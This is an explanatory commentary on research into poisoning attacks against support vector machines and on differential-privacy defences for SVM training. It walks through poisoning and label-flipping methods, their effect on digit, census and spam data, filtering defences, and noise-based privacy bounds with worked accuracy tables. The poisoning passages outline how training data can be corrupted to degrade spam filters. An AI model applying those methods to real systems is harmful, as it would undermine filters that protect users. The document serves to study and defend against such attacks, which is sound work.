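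The second figure is safer to generalise from. Restarting the attack is realistic, since an attacker who knew the training data could do it too, but the single-image result comes from one illustrative run for each pair of digits, while the averages include training sets on which the attack went badly. Even the averages varied a lot between runs, which the authors attribute to the small samples. In such a small training set, 4–6% is only about five images, so neither experiment shows how well the attack would work against an SVM trained on thousands.

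### Other data, stronger attacks

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four later attacks on linear SVMs and kept the most damaging result for each data set. Each attack added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data. The table shows the error before the attack, the increase in percentage points, and two ratios that they use to explain the differences between data sets.

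| Data set | Error before | Increase | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ room for planted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
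| Enron without 3% of points near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if it adds more error than the share of poison it uses. By that standard, the attacks had little or no effect on digits 1 and 7, one of the chapter's own pairs, but were very effective on spam. The Dogfish result, which the paper's text rounds to about 9 points, is less certain. The attackers had access to the test data, and the error on that data alone reached 31.8%. Suya and colleagues regard this as the attack overfitting, so they also considered the error on the training data.

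Their explanation has three parts, all measured along the direction that the clean SVM uses to tell the classes apart. Poisoning is harder when the average members of the two classes are far apart, when each class varies little, and when the permitted range leaves little room for extreme points. For one-dimensional Gaussian data and a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the best attack needs only two locations, the two ends of the permitted range, each with the wrong label. For linear classifiers in general they prove an upper limit:

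error after poisoning ≤ clean SVM's average loss on clean data + ε ℓ(size).

Here ε is the share of poisoned samples, size is the size of the region where planted points are allowed, and ℓ is the loss function. The poisoned SVM minimises its loss on the clean and planted data together, so its total loss can't be higher than the clean SVM's on the same data. The first term is small when the classes are well separated, and the second is small when the permitted region is narrow.

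Suya and colleagues also tested the explanation by letting planted images of 1 and 7 have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, the maximum for a real image. The increase in error went from 2.4 to 15.6 points, even though the clean data had not changed. This is good evidence that room for planted points matters. The evidence on class separation is weaker, because the ratios in the table cover only samples that the clean SVM classified correctly. Over all samples, Adult's first ratio drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although Adult resisted the attacks.

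The low figures for digits do not prove that digits are safe either. For digits 1 and 7, the best attack raised the error to 3.6%, but an approximate version of the upper limit allows 20.1%, so a more damaging attack could exist.

Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using very small data sets, including heavily reduced samples of digits 1 and 7, without comparing rival attacks. They cite four papers for this, including a 2011 study of label noise by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. They also list the 2012 poisoning paper among evaluations that "can be deficient in some aspects", and the criticism of small data sets applies to it because it used only 100 training images. With so few images, the clean data barely constrain a linear SVM's 784 weights in many directions, and an attacker can exploit those directions with a planted image.

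The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differ in more than training set size. The chapter's 15–20% error rates took 4–6% poison, compared with 3% in Suya and colleagues' tests. Its SVM also had a weaker penalty on large weights, which generally gives individual points more influence. Its C = 1 with 100 samples equals a penalty of 0.01 in Suya and colleagues' units, and they used 0.09 for digits, though they report that their conclusions do not depend much on this setting. The chapter's digit results are best read as showing what can happen to a small training set. The chapter is concerned with spam and malware but tests poisoning only on digits, and the Enron results suggest that spam filters may be in more danger than those tests imply. However, the planted points in the Enron tests could combine any feature values within the ranges seen in the data, so they might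 not correspond to emails anyone could write.

### What the attacker must know and control

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the training data. They admit that this is very difficult in practice but defend it as a worst case. They also suggest that an attacker could collect similar data, for example by recording network traffic, and poison a surrogate classifier first. They leave that test to future work, so the chapter tests evasion, but not poisoning, by attackers with limited knowledge.

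The attacker's lack of control over labels is a bigger practical obstacle. The attack requires a particular wrong label on the planted point, but spam filters often take their labels from users, and a spammer can't make recipients mark a message as legitimate. The planted samples would also have to fool the people labelling them, but the attack algorithm doesn't take this into account.

Some attackers do control labels, however. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio, Nelson and colleagues (2022) point to shared spam filters, where an attacker with an ordinary account can report messages falsely, and to PDFrate, which asked users to confirm its decisions. The study's references suggest that it dates from about 2014. Its attacker flips the labels of a limited number of existing samples, without changing their features or adding new samples.

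Finding the worst set of flips is computationally intractable, so Xiao and colleagues devised four approximate methods. One lets labels take values between −1 and +1, follows a gradient derived in the same way as the poisoning gradient, and then rounds the result. Another tries to rotate the boundary as far as possible. In one test on artificial data with an RBF kernel, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real data sets, flipping 20% of the labels brought the error close to 50%, about as bad as guessing. When the flipped labels were chosen at random, or were those nearest to or farthest from the boundary, the error hardly reached 30%. These tests again used small training sets of 500 points and assumed the attacker knew all of them.

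### Cheaper attacks and exact solutions

The chapter's algorithm optimises planted points one at a time, so it may miss combinations that do more damage together. It also has to retrain the SVM at every step. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Gulciftci and Gursoy describe the 2012 paper as one of the first on bilevel poisoning, and note that the amount of computation such attacks require has led researchers to look for shortcuts.

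Beta Poisoning is a shortcut that constructs each poisoned sample without retraining the model. It mixes several samples from the target class, adjusting the proportions to make the mixture as typical of that class as possible. The attacker then adds the mixture to the training data with the other class's label. With enough of these points, a straight boundary can no longer separate the classes.

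The attack is fast, but its planted points end up close together near the centre of the target class, which makes them easier to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four defences that use this clustering. The simplest flags any sample whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. That defence and one other identified the poisoned samples perfectly on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. All four rely on patterns left by one attack, though, and an attacker who knew about them could try spreading the points out.

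Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) address the local-maximum problem in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, which studies a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the SVM's. As in the 2012 derivation, they replace the inner training problem with its optimality conditions, but they give those conditions to a general-purpose solver as constraints instead of differentiating them. The solver searches for the best attack and computes an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The limit would be more useful to a designer, because a failed attack doesn't show that a classifier is safe.

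On eight data sets, their new formulation gave much tighter ceilings than a more direct one within the same time limit, but proving that a particular attack is the best possible remained difficult. Moreira Costa and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of ridge regression, another linear method, in which only toy examples could be solved exactly. Fourteen years after the SVM attack appeared, there is still no practical way to determine the true worst case for data sets of realistic size.

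### Limiting a single point's influence

Biggio and colleagues suggest two kinds of remedy but test neither. The first is to replace the hinge loss with a bounded one such as the ramp loss. Under the hinge loss, a planted point keeps affecting the boundary no matter how badly the SVM misclassifies it. The ramp loss levels off, so a point far enough on the wrong side no longer affects the boundary. But training is then no longer a convex problem, so it takes more computation, and the defender, like the attacker, may find only a local optimum.

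The second remedy is to bound the kernel or the feature values. An RBF kernel never exceeds 1, so a planted point can directly shift any score by at most C, though it can do further harm by changing the other points' weights. The experiment with enlarged pixel values supports bounding features, but the chapter's own tests already kept pixels between 0 and 1, and one planted image still did great damage. Limits on feature values don't restrain label flips, which leave the features unchanged. Bounded kernels didn't help against label flips either. Xiao and colleagues found that an RBF kernel could make matters worse, because a flexible boundary is easier to distort.

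Another way to limit poisoning is to filter suspicious points out of the training data. Suya and colleagues tried a filter from previous studies. With 10% poison on digits 1 and 7, it cut the increase in error due to poisoning from 7.7 points to 1.0, but it doubled the error without any attack, from 1.2% to 2.4%. On Enron, with 3% poison, the increase fell only from 31.9 points to 25.6. The filter worked best on data that were already hard to poison and did little for the spam classifier, which was more vulnerable. They had more success with better features. When they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a neural network, poisoning did less damage the longer the network had trained. The network had been trained on clean data, which a defender would also need.

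## Does an SVM reveal its training data, and can added noise prevent it?

Biggio and colleagues claim in their abstract and conclusion that they demonstrate the feasibility of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on SVMs. The claim is wrong for privacy, because they never carry out a privacy attack. In the privacy part, they describe an attacker, sketch how an attack might work, and then spend most of their space on a defence, for which they give proofs. They also write there that practical attacks on an SVM's training data remain "unexplored".

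The attacker wants to learn the features or label of one training record, such as a patient's entry in the data behind a cancer detector. The attacker knows every other record, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, can query the classifier without limit, and may have planted some of the other records. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the target record and any random numbers used in training. This is a deliberate worst case, like the strongest attacker in the evasion tests.

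### What a released SVM gives away

An SVM with an RBF kernel can leak data without any attack. It scores a new sample by comparing it with the training points that have non-zero weight, so anyone who runs the classifier in its usual form needs those points. A hospital that published such an SVM would also publish the complete records of some of its patients. This problem shaped *Learning in a Large Function Space* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009; published in a journal in 2012), which the chapter summarises. One early remedy replaced the Gaussian kernel with an approximate decision function. According to the literature review in *DPWSS*, a paper on private SVM training, that method offers no provable degree of protection.

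A linear SVM needs only its weights w and bias b to classify, so releasing it doesn't directly publish any training records. Biggio and colleagues sketch an attack that would use w and b to recover one missing record when the attacker knows the others. The attacker would guess the missing record, train an SVM on the known records plus the guess, and compare the result with the released SVM. The derivatives from the poisoning attack describe how an SVM changes when one training point moves, so the attacker could use them to adjust the guess to make the two SVMs more alike, and then repeat.

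*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) shows that attackers with this much knowledge can succeed against models closely related to SVMs. For linear, ridge and logistic regression, the attacker doesn't have to search for the missing record. Training ends when the gradients of all the records' losses, plus the gradient of any penalty on large weights, add up to zero. The attacker can calculate every term except the missing record's, and that term must bring the total to zero. If the model has an offset term, the attacker can then recover the record exactly, however well the model generalises.

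The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover the SVM's hinge loss. If the missing record is on the correct side of the margin and well clear of it, the SVM would be the same without it, so the attacker learns only that the record lies somewhere in that large region. A record on the margin or on the wrong side of it contributes to w, so w gives the attacker more information about it.

Checking a guess about a training record is easier than reconstructing the record from nothing. Balle and colleagues point out that when training is deterministic, an attacker with two candidates for the missing record can train with each and see which resulting model matches the released one. Ordinary SVM training is deterministic because the best w is unique. The test fails if both candidates produce the same SVM, as happens when both are clear of the margin. This test is simpler than the attack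 in the chapter, and running it could have given the abstract's claim some support.

Balle and colleagues also attacked neural networks, by training a second network to reconstruct the missing training image from a model's weights. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the closest image the attacker already had. The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the network's random starting weights. An SVM lacks this protection because its result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

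### Limiting one record's influence

The defence relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what the trainer releases. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a training procedure L that includes some randomness. L is β-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible classifier g,

Pr(L(D) = g) ≤ e^β Pr(L(D′) = g).

For continuous outputs, the definition uses probability densities. Most authors write ε instead of β. A small β means that the released classifier would have been almost as likely if the patient's record had been different, so even someone who knows all the other records learns little about this one. The definition makes no assumptions about where the data come from.

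Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) observe in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that an ordinary SVM doesn't satisfy this definition for any β. If changing one record changes the classifier, the probability of getting the original classifier drops from 1 to 0, and no finite β allows that.

To decide how much randomness to add, Rubinstein and colleagues first work out how far one record can move the weight vector. Three quantities matter:

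- C is the price of margin violations in training, as before.
- F is the number of features the SVM works with, after any kernel mapping.
- κ is the greatest length a sample's feature vector can have.

They treat the offset b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so that w describes the whole classifier.

Let w and w′ be the weight vectors trained on D and D′. Each minimises its own training objective, and the two objectives share all but one record. Because the loss is convex, the shared records can only pull the two solutions together, which leaves

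½‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2C × (largest difference between the two SVMs' scores).

The factor 2C comes from the old and new versions of the changed record, since the hinge loss never has a slope steeper than 1. The scores of the two SVMs can differ by at most κ‖w − w′‖ on any permitted sample. Substituting this and dividing by ‖w − w′‖ gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 4Cκ. The noise calculation needs the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, which is at most √F times the ordinary length. The final bound, called the sensitivity, is therefore

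Δ = 4Cκ√F.

The trainer fits the SVM as usual, then adds an independent random number to each weight. These numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, Δ/β, is also the average size of the noise.

The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. The density of releasing a vector v is proportional to exp(−β‖v − w‖₁/Δ) under D and exp(−β‖v − w′‖₁/Δ) under D′, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The ratio of these densities is at most exp(β‖w − w′‖₁/Δ), which is at most e^β because ‖w − w′‖₁ is at most Δ.

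More privacy, more features and a closer fit to the data all require more noise. The formula doesn't include the number of records n, but designers who want the SVM to converge as the data grow usually shrink C in proportion to 1/n, which also shrinks the noise. If C stays fixed, the noise can be much larger than the SVM's weights. The SVM in the chapter's digit-poisoning experiments had C = 1 and 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so κ is 28 and β = 1 would require noise with a scale of about 3,100, even though no weight in that SVM, which learned from 100 images, could be larger than about 14.

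### The price in accuracy

Biggio and colleagues also give a bound on how far the noise can move the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the private and ordinary SVMs' scores differ by no more than

8CκΦ√F (F + ln(1/δ)) / β

on every sample whose features all lie between −Φ and Φ. Rubinstein and colleagues have a slightly tighter version, with F ln 2 in place of the first F inside the brackets. The table works out an example with κ = 1, Φ = 1, F = 100, β = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1/n.

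| Training records | Noise scale per weight | Chapter's bound on score error | Tighter bound | Typical error on one sample of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

With these settings, an ordinary SVM's scores on samples of length 1 lie between −1 and 1. A guarantee that the error is below 8.2 is therefore useless, but if the error is guaranteed to be below 0.08, only samples fairly close to the boundary can change label.

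The bound is for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy a user would see. It has to hold for all samples in the permitted range at once, including one whose hundred features all equal 1 or −1, with signs that match the noise in the corresponding weights. Such a sample has length 10, ten times what κ = 1 allows in training. For a single sample of length 1, the noise in different weights largely cancels out. The last column gives the standard deviation of the resulting error, which is more than a hundred times smaller than the bound. A private SVM trained on 1,000 records might therefore work quite well, but the theorem can't establish this, and the chapter includes no experiment that measures its accuracy.

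### Curved boundaries and unavoidable losses

Adding noise to the weights αᵢ of an RBF SVM wouldn't protect the training data, because the user would still need the support vectors, which are training samples. The RBF kernel also corresponds to infinitely many features, so the noise formula doesn't apply directly. Rubinstein and colleagues solve both problems with random features, a technique for training on very large data sets. They draw random frequency vectors ρ from the kernel's Fourier transform, which for the RBF kernel is a Gaussian distribution, and replace each sample x with the values cos(ρ·x) and sin(ρ·x), suitably scaled. With enough frequencies, the inner product of two transformed samples approximates their RBF kernel value. The trainer then fits a linear SVM to the new features, adds noise to its weights, and publishes the noisy weights and the frequencies. The frequencies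 don't depend on the training data, so publishing them reveals nothing about it.

With this approximation, halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many frequencies, and more frequencies mean more noise. In the worst-case analysis, to halve the error at the same β, a trainer needs roughly eight times as many records, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Any private method must lose some accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues prove this with two data sets on a line that differ only in the label of one point, but whose SVMs give clearly different scores. A method that followed both SVMs very closely would reveal which data set it had used, so it would not be private. With 1,000 records and C = 1/n, any method that keeps errors below 0.0005 with 95% probability must have a β of at least 2.9. This rules out only near-perfect imitation, and the theory leaves open what is possible at β = 1 for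 errors between 0.0005 and the guaranteed 5.8. The chapter describes such constructed data sets as attacks in unrealistic cases, and they are the closest it comes to a privacy attack.

### Putting the noise into training

Chaudhuri and colleagues developed an alternative method at about the same time. They add a random linear term to the training objective and minimise the altered objective exactly, so the optimisation can partly compensate for the noise. The scale of the noise depends on β, not on the SVM's sensitivity. In their theoretical results and experiments, this method generally performed better than adding noise to the finished weights.

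Their proof requires a loss whose slope changes smoothly, which rules out the hinge loss because it has a kink at the margin. They replace the kink with a short curve, as in the Huber loss, and get a private approximation to an SVM. A shorter curve stays closer to the hinge loss but uses more of the privacy budget. The chapter's method does not require a smooth loss. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, 2015) later proved that adding noise to the output can give private and accurate results for a broad class of convex losses, including ones that are not smooth.

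Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out a leak that the chapter's guarantee doesn't cover. Designers usually choose C by testing several values on held-out data, so the chosen value depends on those records and can reveal information about them. To prevent this, they train classifiers with different settings on separate parts of the data and choose among them partly at random, which requires considerably more data. The chapter's accuracy bound compares private and ordinary SVMs with the same C, although a designer who has to add noise may well prefer a smaller C.

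### Measured accuracy and the choice of β

*Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2025) measures the chapter's type of defence on problems with more than two classes. The usual approach to such problems trains one SVM per class to separate it from the rest. Every record then influences every SVM, so the SVMs have to share the privacy allowance. With ten classes, one per digit, and a total β of 8, each SVM gets only 0.8. Park and colleagues instead train a single SVM for all the classes and add noise to its weights once. They also use a sensitivity bound for two-class SVMs that is half the earlier one, which halves the noise needed for the same guarantee. The table compares the accuracy of the two approaches, both of which allow a failure probability of 0.00001 in the privacy guarantee.

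| Data set | Rubinstein and colleagues' method, β = 1 | Park and colleagues' method, β = 1 | Rubinstein and colleagues' method, β = 8 | Park and colleagues' method, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 18.4% | 88.4% | 76.9% | 92.9% |
| Wearable activity sensors | 57.5% | 88.9% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| Spoken letters | 5.3% | 26.2% | 13.7% | 81.3% |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 31.2% | 28.1% | 38.6% | 47.8% |

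Splitting the allowance partly explains the older method's low scores, so they understate how well it would do in a two-class malware or cancer detector. Even so, noise at β = 1 can ruin a classifier. Adding noise at each training step usually worked better than adding it at the end, and one method that did this reached 69.6% on the vehicle data at β = 1. Park and colleagues chose each method's settings by a grid search at β = 4, and such tuning can itself leak information.

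Accuracy improves as β grows, but whether a large β is safe depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two equally likely candidates, β = 1 limits the chance of picking the right one to 73%, while β = 8 allows up to 99.97%, which is practically no protection. Reconstructing a record from scratch is much harder. Balle and colleagues prove that seeing the model can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most e^β. At β = 8 that factor is about 3,000, so a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of success would still succeed at most 0.3% of the time. In their tests on neural networks, even large values of β prevented the reconstruction of digit images, with almost no loss of accuracy.

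Differential privacy also doesn't prevent every inference about a person. Wu and colleagues studied models that predict a patient's dose of the drug warfarin. Earlier researchers had found a different private method too inaccurate even at β = 5, but adding noise to the output gave accurate models at β = 0.1. The more accurate models were also more useful for model inversion, in which an attacker uses the model with a patient's dose and background details to infer a genetic marker. The attack can exploit the general relationship between genes and dose, which a good model has to capture even without that patient's record in the training data.
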